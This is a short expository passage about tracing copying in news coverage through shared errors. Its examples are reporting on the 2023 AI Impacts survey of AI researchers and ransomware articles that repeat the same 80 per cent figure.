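Shared errors suggest that writers copied each other, because people who misread the same source independently tend to make different mistakes. The first news stories about the 2023 survey made different mistakes. Gizmodo mixed up two questions, IT Brew called a median an average, and FOX 9 omitted the words "at least". This suggests that each outlet worked from the paper or AI Impacts' post and read it carelessly. The ransomware articles look more like copying, since two sites published nearly the same sentences about the 80 per cent figure.

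This clue is weaker for people who copy accurately, because they leave no errors to compare. The repeated surveys allow another check. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell in 2023, so writers who had cited the older figure and were following the survey should have switched to the new one. Nobody seems to have counted how many did.
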